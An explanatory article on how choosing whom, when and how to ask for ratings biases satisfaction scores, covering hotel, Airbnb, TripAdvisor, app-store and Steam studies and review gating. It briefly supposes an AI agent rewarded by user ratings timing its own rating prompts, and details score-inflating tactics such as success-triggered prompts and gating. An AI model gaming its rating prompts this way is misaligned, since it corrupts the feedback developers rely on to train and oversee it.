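# Strategic timing and solicitation of user satisfaction ratings

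## What a satisfaction rating measures and who controls the asking

A satisfaction rating is a user's score for how satisfied they are with a product, a service or someone's work, usually from one to five stars. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is a rating on a two-point scale. Companies use the average rating as a measure of quality, but it also depends on which users answered, when they answered and how they were asked, so whoever controls the request can influence the score.

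The *rated party* is the person, firm, app or AI agent whose work the user scores. A *solicitation* is any request for a rating, whether a pop-up, an email, a survey call or a spoken request. A *prompt* is a single request that reaches one user at one moment. *Organic* ratings are those that users give without being asked.

### What depends on the score

Sterner's survey of the empirical research, *Biases in online reputation systems* (2026), found broad agreement that sellers with more and better reviews sell more and charge higher prices. Platforms also use scores to decide what buyers see. Ratings and reviews can influence where an app ranks in search, according to Apple's *App Store search*. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, tells developers that it is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%, according to *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

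Some people can lose work because of their ratings. A US Uber driver's rating is the average of their last 500 rider ratings, and under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), a driver whose average falls below their city's minimum can lose access to part or all of the platform. The minimum for Minneapolis–St Paul was 4.5 (Uber, 2023). A driver who receives only fives and ones falls below 4.5 when more than one rating in eight is a one. Uber excludes some low ratings, such as those that riders give because of traffic.

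Developers train AI models on user ratings. In an update on April 25, 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signal, the number a model is trained to increase. It also looks at those counts when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help choose training examples. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) starts from heart reactions, which are rare but easy to interpret and correlate with longer-term satisfaction.

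### Who does the asking

Most customers never write a review, so platforms ask for them, but who controls the request varies. Since October 2019, Steam has prompted players after about three hours of play, a rule Steam sets itself. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* lets app developers choose when to ask and advises them to pick a moment when users are most likely to feel satisfied. Uber riders can rate at the end of each trip or later from the receipt. The driver doesn't control that screen but can ask the rider in person for five stars.

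It is convenient to let the rated party ask for ratings, because it is already in contact with the customer and knows when the job is done. It also wants ratings, since a listing with very few puts buyers off. But it wants good ones, and Sterner cites work by Li and Hitt on how sellers can encourage reviews from customers who are likely to be favourable. Shop and call-centre staff can go further and tell a customer which score to give, which is called *coaching*. An AI agent whose reward depends on user ratings would be in the same position if its operator let it decide when the rating prompt appears.

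### Three levers and two effects

Whoever controls the asking chooses whom to ask, when, and how. These choices change the score in two ways.

- A **selection effect** is a change in the average score because a different set of people or experiences enters it.
- A **reporting shift** is a change in the score that the same person gives for the same experience, because of the moment or manner of asking.

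Choosing whom to ask affects ratings only by changing who responds. Review gating is the clearest example, since the firm first finds out who is pleased and then sends only those people to the public rating. The timing and manner of the request affect both who responds and what score they give. An email that arrives three weeks after a purchase may reach a customer whose memory has faded, which changes the score, and it also loses customers who no longer care enough to open it. A plea at the counter may raise scores and may also draw ratings from people who would otherwise have said nothing.

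Uneven sampling and reporting shifts need different corrections. If a firm knows how likely each experience was to produce a rating, it can give more weight to the kinds it under-sampled. Reweighting can't correct a reporting shift, because every score the firm collected already contains the shift.

### The formula

Take every experience that somebody could have rated: every trip, session or purchase. For each one, let

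- *y* be the rating the person would give if someone asked neutrally at a fixed time,
- *p* be the chance that the experience draws a request and the person answers it,
- *d* be the reporting shift, the amount by which the actual moment and manner of asking move the score away from *y*.

The average that the firm collects is then about

**mean(*y*) + Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*) + mean(*p* × *d*) / mean(*p*)**

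Each experience enters the collected average with weight *p* and value *y* + *d*, so the average is mean(*p* × (*y* + *d*)) divided by mean(*p*). The three terms follow because mean(*p* × *y*) equals mean(*p*) × mean(*y*) plus Cov(*p*, *y*). The result is approximate because who answers depends partly on chance, and the approximation improves as ratings accumulate.

In words, mean(*y*) is the score the firm would get if it could put the same neutral question to everybody and everybody answered.

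The middle term is the selection effect. Its covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is positive when better experiences are more likely to be rated, negative when worse ones are, and zero when *p* and *y* have no linear relation, as when every experience is equally likely to be rated. *Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) gives this term for surveys with nonresponse, and the same expression for web surveys that anyone may choose to fill in. The term therefore also covers organic ratings, with *p* as the chance that a person volunteers one.

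The last term is the average reporting shift among those who answer, with each person weighted by *p*. It does not include the effect a plea would have had on the scores of people who never heard it.

Survey statisticians have long added the two errors together. *Can Nonresponse Followup Increase Total Bias?* (Biemer, 2009) defines total bias for yes-or-no questions as nonresponse bias plus measurement bias. It tests the worry that following up with reluctant people reduces nonresponse bias but increases measurement bias, because they answer less accurately. In its simulations, more follow-up could increase total bias when nonresponse bias was very small to begin with, but the increase was small even under extreme assumptions. This is some reassurance for anyone planning to follow up with customers who don't respond, though it comes from a model that Biemer was still validating.

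### A worked example

Suppose 70% of a service's sessions succeed and 30% fail, and users would rate the successes 4.6 on average and the failures 2.5. The true mean rating is 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.97.

The service now switches to a *success-triggered prompt*, which appears only after an event that suggests the user is pleased. Only ratings from successful sessions enter the average, which rises by 0.63 to 4.6 even though no user has had a better session.

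If 30% of the users who see the prompt answer it, *p* is 0.3 for a success and 0 for a failure. With *d* still at zero, the formula gives the same figure.

- mean(*p*) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- mean(*p* × *y*) = 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966
- Cov(*p*, *y*) = 0.966 − 0.21 × 3.97 = 0.1323
- Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*) = 0.1323 / 0.21 = 0.63

The 30% cancels out. With a response rate of 2% or 90% the gain would still be 0.63.

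Asking everybody does not guarantee the true mean either. If 30% of users answer after a success but only 10% after a failure, the collected average is 4.34, which is 0.37 too high even without any manipulation. If the two rates are reversed, the average falls to 3.42. Both biases occur in practice. Most online ratings are very positive, but Sterner cites Karaman's study of hotel reviews, in which very unsatisfied guests posted more often than very satisfied ones.

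If the success-triggered prompt also arrives while the user is still pleased with the result, and this adds 0.2 to each score, the collected average is 4.8. That is 0.83 above the true mean, with 0.63 due to selection and 0.2 due to this reporting shift, but the firm cannot separate the two effects from its dashboard.

### Why the response rate is a poor guide

A higher response rate can come with a more biased score. In the example, the service that asks only after successes has the more biased score, but it gets answers to 30% of its prompts, compared with 24% for the service that asks everybody. People who judge surveys often look first at the response rate, which would mislead them here.

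Bethlehem lists low response as something that enlarges the bias, which is right as long as the spread in *p* stays the same while its mean falls. His example is a 2006 Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of some 12.8 million adults filled in, an average response probability of 1.3%. The bias could in principle reach 8.6 standard deviations of the variable measured, compared with at most 0.8 for a random-sample survey with 60% response. It would reach 8.6 only if the few who answered all held one view and everyone else held another.

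Nonresponse usually causes much less bias in actual surveys. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also cites a comparison of two versions of a Pew Research Center survey, one with 25% response and one with 50%, in which 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. Bias is worse when the subject of the question also affects who answers. People who do volunteer work respond to surveys more often than others, so surveys with low response rates overstate volunteering, and standard demographic weighting doesn't correct this. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because the experience a person is rating is often also the reason they rate it.

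### Scores that move by themselves

The formula treats *y* as a fixed number, but a person's view of a firm is less stable than that. *Over-Time Variation in Individual's Customer Satisfaction scores* (Dawes, Stocchi and Dall'Olmo Riley, 2020) compared two surveys, six weeks apart, of 12,876 loyalty-card members of a furniture retailer in Germany, none of whom had a recorded purchase in between. On a scale of 1 to 7, only 49% gave the same score both times, yet the overall average on each of the three questions stayed the same. *y* is therefore best read as the average score a person would give if asked neutrally many times, and a reporting shift as a change in that average. A single customer changing a 5 to a 6 is not enough to show such a shift.

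Customers who gave a 1 on the general satisfaction question in the first survey averaged 2.6 in the second. This is regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually low score tend to give a more ordinary one next time. A firm that contacts only its lowest scorers, apologises and asks again will therefore record an improvement even if the apology had no effect.

### Mean shift, noise and serial correlation

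Sterner's survey treats such errors more generally, modeling each rating as the seller's true reputation plus an error and grouping the errors by their effect on the collected score.

A *mean shift* is an error that biases ratings in one direction. Selection effects, reporting shifts and fake reviews are all examples. More ratings of the same kind do not reduce the error, because each new one is biased in the same direction.

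*Noise* is random variation that favors neither higher nor lower ratings, such as the drift that Dawes and colleagues found, and it averages out over many ratings. If single ratings vary by about one star, the average of the 500 ratings in Uber's window varies by roughly 0.045 of a star by chance. The selection effect in the worked example is fourteen times as large and would not shrink with 500,000 ratings.

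*Serial correlation* arises when raters see earlier ratings and shift their own towards them. Sterner describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site, in which an artificial positive first vote raised the probability of later positive votes by 32%. Collecting more ratings helps little, since later ratings partly repeat earlier ones. A seller who asks pleased customers first may therefore also raise the organic ratings that follow.

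The formula covers only the mean shift. Its baseline *y* is what actual users would say if someone asked them neutrally, whereas Sterner defines true reputation as the verdict of a hypothetical objective reviewer. What users would say can differ from quality for reasons unrelated to asking, such as price. *Harvesting Ratings* starts from the observation that consumers rate a product more favourably when they think they got good value, so a low-quality firm can cut its price for a while, collect good ratings and benefit from them later. Even perfectly neutral asking would not remove this effect of price on ratings.

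Sterner's best example of how large a mean shift can be in practice is eBay, where over 99% of feedback was positive. In the study he summarises, Dellarocas and Wood used the timing of feedback and the cases where only one side left any to estimate that buyers were satisfied in just 78.9% of transactions. Buyers and sellers rated each other in those years, and buyers feared a bad rating in return. Some unhappy buyers stayed silent, which is selection, and others could avoid retaliation by leaving praise they did not mean, which is a reporting shift. The 78.9% depends on a model of why people stay silent, so it is less precise than the decimal suggests, but a gap of twenty points leaves plenty of room for error in the model.

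Dellarocas and Wood had to estimate because nobody observes the ratings that people did not give. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, make the same point about the covariance in the formula, which is hard to estimate because of nonresponse. For solicited ratings, *p* is the chance that a prompt appears (the *ask probability*) multiplied by the chance that the user answers it. A firm that sets the ask probability in advance and records it for every interaction knows that factor exactly, so it only has to estimate the chance that the user answers.

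## Asking every customer or waiting for volunteers

A firm that wants ratings can send every customer a request or publish whatever arrives unprompted. Firms ask mainly because people with ordinary experiences seldom volunteer ratings. The main drawbacks are that solicited reviews can have higher scores and less detail, and that asking may discourage customers who used to write unprompted. Four large studies of hotel and travel companies partly support both approaches. Their results seem to conflict because the studies differ in which customers had stayed silent before the request and in who sent the request.

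### Which customers volunteer

*Extremity bias* is the tendency of people with very good or very bad experiences to rate more often than people with moderate ones. Online ratings typically form a J shape, with a small peak at one star, few ratings in the middle and a large peak at five. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found this polarity on most of them, to a degree that depended on how selective customers were about what they reviewed. The shape alone does not prove a bias, because a representative sample would also form a J if most guests loved a hotel and a few hated it. Testing for bias requires ratings from customers who did not post publicly.

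*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses data from a hotel group with more than 4,000 hotels. The group emailed guests a private satisfaction survey, usually two days after checkout, with answers from 1 to 10. In 2014 it began inviting a random quarter of the people who completed the survey to post a review on its own website. The rest could still post one there unprompted. Karaman therefore had private scores for 389,789 loyalty-program members, most of whom never posted a review, and could compare the 96,646 who received an invitation with those who did not.

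Among guests without an invitation, those who scored their stay 4 or lower made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of reviewers. Guests who gave a 7 or 8 made up 30% of survey takers but a little over 15% of reviewers.

The invitation made all guests much more likely to post, and the increase was proportionally largest among middling guests. Karaman's estimates imply that a guest who privately gave a 7 had about a 0.2% chance of posting unprompted and a 37% chance after an invitation. The chance rose from 1.5% to 59% for a guest who gave a 1, and from 0.6% to 60% for a guest who gave a 10. The most eager group was more than six times as likely to post as the least eager without an invitation, but less than twice as likely with one.

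A firm that emails its customers cold should not expect rates this high. Everyone in the sample had just finished a survey, and Karaman attributes the rates to the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request tend to agree to a larger one.

Karaman used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the private scores of reviewers with those of all survey takers. If *a* is the share of all survey takers with a given private score and *b* is the share of reviewers with that score, the divergence is the sum of *a* × log(*a*/*b*) over all the scores. It equals zero when the two distributions match. It was 0.078 for volunteers and 0.016 for invited guests, so the invited sample was much more representative.

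In Karaman's simulation of a typical hotel, inviting every guest to leave a review, rather than none, barely changed the average public score. It was 4.51 stars with invitations and 4.49 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both were about a tenth of a star too high, since the average private score converted to 4.41 stars.

A more representative sample can have the same error in its mean because errors at opposite ends of the scale offset each other. Angry and delighted guests were both overrepresented among volunteers, and the angry guests' low ratings offset part of the upward bias from the delighted ones. Invitations reduced the overrepresentation of both groups. Asking guests for ratings would therefore not have given a firm a more accurate average, but it would have given a much better estimate of how many guests had a mediocre stay.

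The 4.41 doesn't represent all guests either, since only about 2% of those who received the survey email filled it in. If satisfied guests are more likely to answer surveys, both public averages overstate the true average by more than a tenth.

Many volunteers also moved their score towards the hotel's existing average, which they saw on a page they had to pass through before posting. Karaman calls this conformity. Of the volunteers who had privately given 6 out of 10, 56% posted the equivalent three stars and 23% posted four. Of the invited guests with the same private score, who saw no earlier reviews during the process, 91% posted three stars and 4% posted four. Inertia may partly explain why invited guests changed their scores less, because the invitation form filled in the star rating from the survey score and left the guest to change it. Conformity made the volunteers' ratings more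 representative, since it pulled extreme scores towards the middle.

The invitations may also have moved complaints from one website to another. The group tested them at about 250 hotels for one week in January 2014. Karaman counted TripAdvisor reviews over 120 days for the 151 test hotels in the United States and for 2,140 others, and found 48% fewer one-star reviews at the test hotels than the comparison predicted. No other star level changed significantly. The estimated drop is about 0.14 reviews per hotel, or about twenty reviews in total, so the percentage is based on few reviews. If the effect is real, a firm that asks for reviews on its own website keeps some of its worst ones off TripAdvisor, where travelers compare hotels.

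### Why people with ordinary experiences stay silent

The usual explanation for extremity bias is that people get more out of telling others about an extreme experience. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, proposed that people with moderate experiences are just as willing to write a review at first but drop out sooner, because they forget or other tasks take priority. They call this *attrition*.

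In their model, each customer who has not yet posted does so on a given day with probability *r*. Those who don't post drop out of the pool with probability *f*. Out of *N* customers, the expected number of reviews on day *t* is then

***N* × *r* × [(1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]^(*t* − 1)**

The attrition account gives everyone the same *r* and gives moderate customers a higher *f*.

Suppose 1,000 customers had an extreme experience and 1,000 a moderate one, and *r* is 10% for all of them. On the first day each group writes 100 reviews. Then 10% of the remaining extreme customers and 50% of the remaining moderate ones drop out, leaving 810 extreme and 450 moderate customers. On the second day the extreme group writes 81 reviews and the moderate group 45, so 64% of that day's reviews are extreme. If the platform emails everyone who has not yet posted before the second day, and this brings all the dropouts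 back, each group has 900 potential reviewers and writes 90 reviews, so only 50% are extreme.

Two rival explanations predict instead that bringing dropouts back should add mostly extreme reviews. One is that people with extreme experiences are more inclined to post, and the other is that there are more of them. The first explanation predicts this only when few people post on any one day, and in the experiment fewer than 1% of those who had not yet received an email posted on the first day after their trip.

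Brandes and colleagues ran that experiment with a large European travel platform in the summer of 2017. It covered 189,842 hotel bookings, which produced 35,238 reviews on a scale from 1 to 6. Customers were randomly assigned to receive their first review request one, two, five or nine days after their trip, unless they had already posted a review. On the first day, 55% of reviews from customers who had received the email were extreme (a 1, 2, 3 or 6), compared with 61% from customers who had not yet been emailed. Emails sent on the second and fifth days had a similar effect. Each comparison used reviews written the same number of days after the trip, so fading memories cannot explain the difference.

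The result counts against the idea that people with moderate experiences stay silent only because they have little to gain from writing. It is less conclusive about forgetting, because the email also linked to the rating form, which made reviewing easier, and the model leaves out this effect. The result also doesn't establish how the average rating changed, since the share of extreme reviews fell at both ends of the scale. It does imply that a plain request can correct much of the imbalance without payment.

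### Paying customers who ignored the first request

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyzes Airbnb's test of paying guests for reviews, which ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had bookings but no reviews. Airbnb already asked every guest for a review after checkout and sent a reminder to those who had not written one after eight or nine days. For a random half of the listings, the reminder offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review.

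The coupon raised the review rate by 53%, from 24.17% to 37.01%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. Both groups received a reminder, so these differences measure the effect of the coupon beyond that of the reminder. If the coupon did not change the scores of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3. Fradkin and Holtz conclude that the coupon drew reviews from people with mediocre experiences and cheaper stays.

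Even so, 63% of the guests who received the coupon offer wrote nothing, and guests who had complained to Airbnb were still less likely to review than other guests, so the average of 4.41 was probably still too high.

A review induced by the coupon raised a listing's bookings by about 9% over the next 120 days, but the bookings were for shorter stays, and neither total nights nor revenue rose measurably. One reason is that most of these listings would soon have had reviews anyway. Of the listings without the coupon, 72.8% eventually received at least one review, compared with 78.4% of those with it. Airbnb also displayed star ratings only after a listing had three of them, and rounded them to the nearest half star, which hid most of the difference in ratings.

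### Higher scores and vaguer reviews on TripAdvisor

*The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against asking. In 2012, TripAdvisor began letting hotels collect reviews from guests after their stay, while Expedia had no equivalent tool. The researchers compared how a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews changed after it joined the program with how its Expedia reviews changed over the same period. A renovation or a new manager should affect reviews on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone suggests that the requests caused it. The data covered more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels, according to Wang.

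Hotels that joined received 34.3% more reviews on TripAdvisor, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. Reviews became 16.9% shorter, and the number of organic reviews fell by 15.5%. A hotel that used to receive 100 reviews a month would now receive about 134, roughly 85 organic and 50 solicited, so about three in ten solicited reviews only replaced lost organic ones.

Solicited reviews also differed in content, leaning towards general praise such as comments on staff courtesy and overall satisfaction, while organic reviews discussed room equipment, internet speed, breakfast and parking. Delay cannot explain this difference, even though people describe distant events more abstractly, because solicited reviews tended to appear sooner after the stay. In the online appendix by Gao and colleagues, 84% of solicited reviews appeared in the same month as the stay, compared with 70% of organic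 ones.

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the loss in organic reviews came from *motivational crowding-out*, in which a request makes a voluntary contribution feel like a favor to a company and people stop making it. Habitual organic reviewers wrote fewer reviews in total, counting both solicited and organic ones. Substitution, in which guests who would have written anyway use the convenient link in the email, would do little harm and would have left that total unchanged.

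The size of that fall depends on who counts as an organic reviewer. The appendix estimates imply a fall of about 30% among organic reviewers who were active before the program began, but only about 8% when the researchers classified people by the kind of review they mostly wrote. The larger figure may include people who would have stopped reviewing anyway.

### Who sends the request

| Study | Who chose the recipients | Comparison group | Effect on ratings |
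|---|---|---|---|
| Karaman | Random draw among survey takers | Guests with no invitation | Average about the same, fewer extremes |
| Brandes and colleagues | Travel platform, which emailed everyone who had not reviewed | Customers whose email had not yet gone out | Extreme share 55% instead of 61% |
| Fradkin and Holtz | Airbnb, which emailed every eligible guest | Guests who got a reminder without a coupon | Average down from 4.48 to 4.41 |
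| Gao and colleagues | The hotel, directly or through a partner firm | The same hotels on Expedia | Average up by 0.151 |

The findings differ partly because different kinds of guests had been silent. Karaman's volunteers included many angry guests, so adding milder ones did not change the average. The Airbnb guests had already ignored at least one request, and those persuaded by $25 were less enthusiastic than those who had responded without payment.

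That doesn't explain why scores rose on TripAdvisor, where the hotels being rated supplied the addresses. TripAdvisor (2013) launched Review Express to let registered businesses send bulk emails to their guests, and Skift's *TripAdvisor’s plan to get another 100 million reviews*, a travel-news report, describes hotels uploading up to 1,000 addresses at a time. Under that process, a hotel could leave out a guest who had complained at the front desk.

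Between November 2014 and October 2015, the Australian serviced-apartment firm Meriton kept TripAdvisor's review requests from reaching guests it expected to be critical, either by adding letters to their email addresses or by withholding the addresses. The Federal Court found the conduct misleading or deceptive, according to *Court finds Meriton misled and deceived consumers on TripAdvisor*, published by the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator. The court later ordered Meriton to pay A$3 million for the conduct, which management had directed staff to carry out, according to the ACCC's *Meriton to pay $3 million for misleading consumers on TripAdvisor*.

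TripAdvisor's rules treat asking for reviews only from guests who reported a good experience as fraud, according to the law firm Vorys' *How to Remove Fraudulent TripAdvisor Reviews*. Because the press reported that hotels were doing this anyway, Karaman considered Review Express data unsuitable for measuring the effect of asking.

Gao and colleagues' appendix contains many robustness checks but no test for selective emailing. A summary by Wang's university, HKUST (2025), cites the program's strict policies against review fraud and the label on every solicited review. Readers can see from the label that a guest wrote at the hotel's request, but not which guests never got an email.

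Some of the appendix results are consistent with hotels being selective in requesting reviews. Ratings rose by 0.189 stars among hotels whose first solicited reviews came through their own requests, and by 0.120 among chain hotels. However, the margins of error overlap, and independent hotels may have had more room to improve. Wang reports that the rise was largest for smaller, cheaper and lower-rated hotels, which fits either explanation.

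Two other causes could produce the same rise even if the hotels did not select which guests to ask. Guests may give a higher score when the request comes in the hotel's name, which would be a reporting shift. Or TripAdvisor's volunteers may have been harsher than the average guest, in which case the higher score was more accurate. Wang calls the ratings inflated, but the study had no private scores to compare them with. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a record of which guests the hotels left out, or a random draw like the one in Karaman's study.

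### What speaks for each choice

Asking every customer is better when the purpose is to learn how they fared, because it is the only way to hear from the large group with middling experiences. It matters most when few people volunteer, since a handful of angry or delighted customers can then determine the score. Asking also helps a new product with no ratings, though the Airbnb result suggests the benefit is small where ratings would soon arrive anyway.

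Waiting for volunteers is better when readers need detail more than numbers, or when a firm has plenty of organic reviews and a good score. Wang found that such firms gain least from asking, and they have the most organic reviews to lose. Waiting also makes sense when the rated party would control the mailing list and nobody could check it, because volunteers, though a skewed sample, are not picked by the rated party.

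Where someone independent can send the requests, asking a random sample of customers is a reasonable compromise. In Karaman's study, inviting a quarter of a hotel group's customers was enough to make the ratings far more representative, and it spared the rest a request. Sampling may still discourage some unsolicited reviews. Gao and colleagues found that people who had never written a solicited review cut back on unsolicited ones more than similar people who had, so some volunteers may lose interest once they see that a hotel collects reviews, even if it never emails them.

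## Prompting only after a success

Prompting only after a success makes users more likely to be asked about good experiences than bad ones, whereas random sampling gives both the same chance of a request. Mobile apps are the best-documented case. Apple and Google control how the rating prompt looks and how often it appears, but each developer chooses when to show it.

### How an app-store prompt works

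An iPhone app that wants a rating has to go through the operating system.

1. The app calls a function named `requestReview` once the user meets the conditions that the developer has set.
2. iOS checks whether it may show this user a prompt. It shows nothing if the user has switched off rating requests for all apps, or if this app's prompt has already appeared three times in the past 365 days.
3. Otherwise iOS displays Apple's standard card. The user can choose one to five stars, add a written review or dismiss the card with a tap.
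4. The App Store adds the rating to the app's average. The app does not learn whether the card appeared or what the user chose.

Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* describes the function and the cap. According to Apple's design guidelines, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), iOS also checks whether the user has already given feedback. In *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, a developer explains on Apple's forum that someone who has rated an app should see its prompt again only for a new version and after more than 365 days. That developer's users were seeing it sooner, and another developer describes a similar problem in *Urgent*, so the limits may not always hold.

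Android works similarly. Google limits how often a user sees the rating card but does not publish the limit, and it warns that a second request within a month may show nothing. It therefore tells developers to "target the best possible moment". Such limits protect users from constant requests but also give developers a reason to save each request for the moment most likely to earn five stars.

### Choosing the moment and the user

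Apple suggests asking for a rating when the user has completed an action, a level or a task. Its sample code waits until the user has finished a three-step process four times, then pauses for two seconds on the final screen before asking.

Developers choose similar moments to ask for ratings. Mauldin's *A Better Way To Request App Ratings* quotes the developer of the to-do app Clear as saying that it waited until someone had used it for a few weeks and had just cleared a list. The language app Babbel asks after a user finishes a lesson. Google's *CyberAgent maintains high Play store rating* says the Japanese game *IDOLY PRIDE* asks right after a player first uses the rarest kind of ticket. Replit, whose software helps people build apps, tells its users to ask after a win, a new high score or a level up.

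Some developers combine several signals into a score. *How to hack your app store ratings* gives code for what its author, Lähteenlahti, calls a happiness engine. Users earn points that fade over time. Opening the app earns 1 point with a half-life of one day, using a key feature earns 5 with a half-life of two days, and subscribing earns 10 with a half-life of 14 days. The app asks for a rating when the total reaches 16, then waits at least 14 days before asking again.

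With these settings, a user who opens the app once a day and does nothing else never gets above 2 points, so the app never asks them for a rating. Someone who also uses the key feature every day passes 16 points on the sixth day, and a new subscriber who uses the feature twice in one session passes 16 immediately. The app therefore asks its most committed users first and never asks indifferent ones, without first asking anyone whether they are happy.

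Developers also avoid prompting some users. The photo-storage app Keepsafe tested a rule that blocked the prompt for seven days after a crash. Superwall's *Boost Your App's Rating With Remotely Configurable Review Requests* advertises a tool that chooses which users to prompt based on their behavior, and promises to keep "one-star moments away from the store". A developer could use similar targeting to skip anyone who recently complained to customer support.

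### Apple's reasons and the bias

Apple gives two main reasons for its advice on timing. A request at the end of a task doesn't interrupt the user, and people who have used an app for longer can give better feedback. Both are good reasons to wait until the user knows the app and has reached a pause, but the pause doesn't have to follow a success. A game could ask after a lost level without being any more disruptive than after a won one. Steam's prompt doesn't depend on how the session went.

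Waiting for a success causes both a selection effect and a reporting shift. The selection effect is weaker here than in the earlier worked example, because a store rating covers the whole app. The app still asks a learner who abandons three lessons and finishes a fourth. It mostly misses people who gave up early, whose opinions matter a lot to someone deciding whether to download the app.

Defenders reply that store ratings were too low to begin with. Lähteenlahti argues that people are far more likely to complain in public than to praise, and Business 2 Community similarly argues that prompts give the "silent majority" its proper weight against a vocal minority. This may well be true of many apps, but it is a reason to ask more users, which an app could do at neutral moments, much as Karaman's hotel group invited guests at random. A success trigger may overcorrect, and the developer can't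 tell without a neutral sample for comparison.

Gruber (2026) quotes the app developer Terry Godier, who argues that App Store scores now reflect skill at prompting more than the quality of the app. Godier adds that a four-star rating lowers the average of any app above 4.0, even when the review calls the app a favorite. A developer with a 4.7 therefore gains from asking only people who will give a five. Gruber wants Apple to remove the function and forbid prompts. This would end this kind of selection, but scores would then come only from users who rate without being asked.

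### Review gating and the store rules

Review gating asks users directly whether they are satisfied rather than inferring it from their behavior. The app shows a question such as "Are you enjoying this app?", and users who tap "No" get a private feedback form instead of the store rating prompt.

Mauldin's company built a gate like this for a business news app. Three days after users first opened the app, a dialog asked whether their experience was good or bad, then invited satisfied users to leave a review and the others to get in touch. The app's rating rose from 1.5 to 4.5 stars. Mauldin credits the improvements that users' emails made possible, but the gate also kept complaints out of the store, and nobody separated the two effects. He rejects the charge that gating is a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, provided that the firm reads and answers the complaints. He argued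 partly that developers could not reply to App Store reviews, but now they can. Developers can also offer every user a support address without choosing who gets to rate.

Google's *3 steps to earn higher user ratings* (2015) recommended gating, in which developers first ask whether the user is happy and then offer different channels depending on the answer. Google now forbids any question about the user's opinion before or during the prompt, such as "Do you like the app?" With iOS 11, Apple began requiring developers to use its own prompt, according to MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017).

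The current rules come from Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, Google's *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* and Google's technical documentation.

| Practice | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own rating dialog | Forbidden | Developers must show Google's card unaltered |
| A question about satisfaction first | No explicit ban, but "filtered" feedback can lead to expulsion | Forbidden |
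| Rewards for ratings | Can lead to expulsion | Forbidden |
| Making people rate the app in order to use it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Prompts per user | Three in 365 days | Unpublished limit |

Apple revised its guidelines in June 2026, but the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026) lists no changes to the rules on ratings. Gating can also break consumer law, as it did in the Meriton case over hotel reviews.

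Companies still promote sending only happy users to the store's rating prompt. Superwall suggests an "Enjoying the app?" screen that does this, and Lähteenlahti recommends a question almost identical to Google's example of a forbidden question.

Neither company forbids developers from working out which users are pleased without asking them. An app that records crashes, finished lessons and subscriptions can filter its users about as well as a yes-or-no question could. Apple's own advice generally supports this approach, and its recent enforcement may even encourage it. According to RevenueCat, which publishes guides for app developers, Apple has started rejecting apps that ask for ratings during onboarding, the introduction for new users. Some of these apps had collected thousands of five-star ratings from people who had not yet done anything meaningful in them. RevenueCat recommends the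 happiness engine instead.

### Staff who choose whom to survey

Shop staff can do the same thing by hand. Many stores print a survey invitation at the bottom of the receipt. Toister Solutions' *9 Underhanded Ways to Boost Your Survey Scores* describes how an employee can circle the invitation and write their name on it for a happy customer, but tear it off before handing the receipt to a grumpy one. Managers can do something similar by surveying only simple contacts, such as customers who completed a self-service transaction, which leaves out those who got stuck and phoned for help. Toister advises looking for any point where an employee can manually control who gets a survey. His account is based on experience in customer service and has no figures on how common these tricks are.

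If a call centre's survey scores whoever ends the call, an agent can also avoid a low rating by transferring an angry caller to a colleague. Suppose two equally good agents each take 100 calls, and in each set 90 callers would give a 4.6 and 10 angry ones a 2.0. Both agents should average 4.34. If one of them transfers all ten angry callers to the other, the averages become 4.60 and 4.13. Unlike torn receipts, which raise the whole shop's score, the transfers leave the centre's overall average at 4.34, so a manager who watches only the total will not notice.

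### How large the effect is

The best independent measurement comes from Steam, which prompts players for a review after a certain amount of playing time. Chen and colleagues used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, each showing how long the reviewer had played. Steam doesn't publish the threshold or label prompted reviews, so they inferred a three-hour threshold from the largest jump in review counts in half of the games and confirmed it in the other half. They then compared reviews written just under and just over three hours of play, both before and after Steam introduced the prompt.

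Before Steam introduced the prompt, reviews were about equally common just above and just below the three-hour mark. Afterwards, there were 4.25 times as many just above it as just below. The prompt also raised the positive share at the mark by 6.6 percentage points. About 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews written just below the mark. A prompt that isn't tied to success can therefore produce very favorable ratings, probably because people who dislike a game seldom play it for three hours. Prompting only after a success might raise the positive share further, but the Steam data can't show by how much.

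The prompt also made scores less sensitive to change. Before the prompt, when a game's score among players with under two hours moved by ten points, the score among players with three to four hours moved by about 7.3 points in the same direction. Afterwards it moved by only 1.8. For players just below the threshold, the figure fell much less, from 8.1 to 6.4. Even with the prompt, a game's overall score still fell by 2.9 points around serious failures that its developer had publicly acknowledged.

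The evidence on success-triggered prompts in mobile apps is much weaker, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell.

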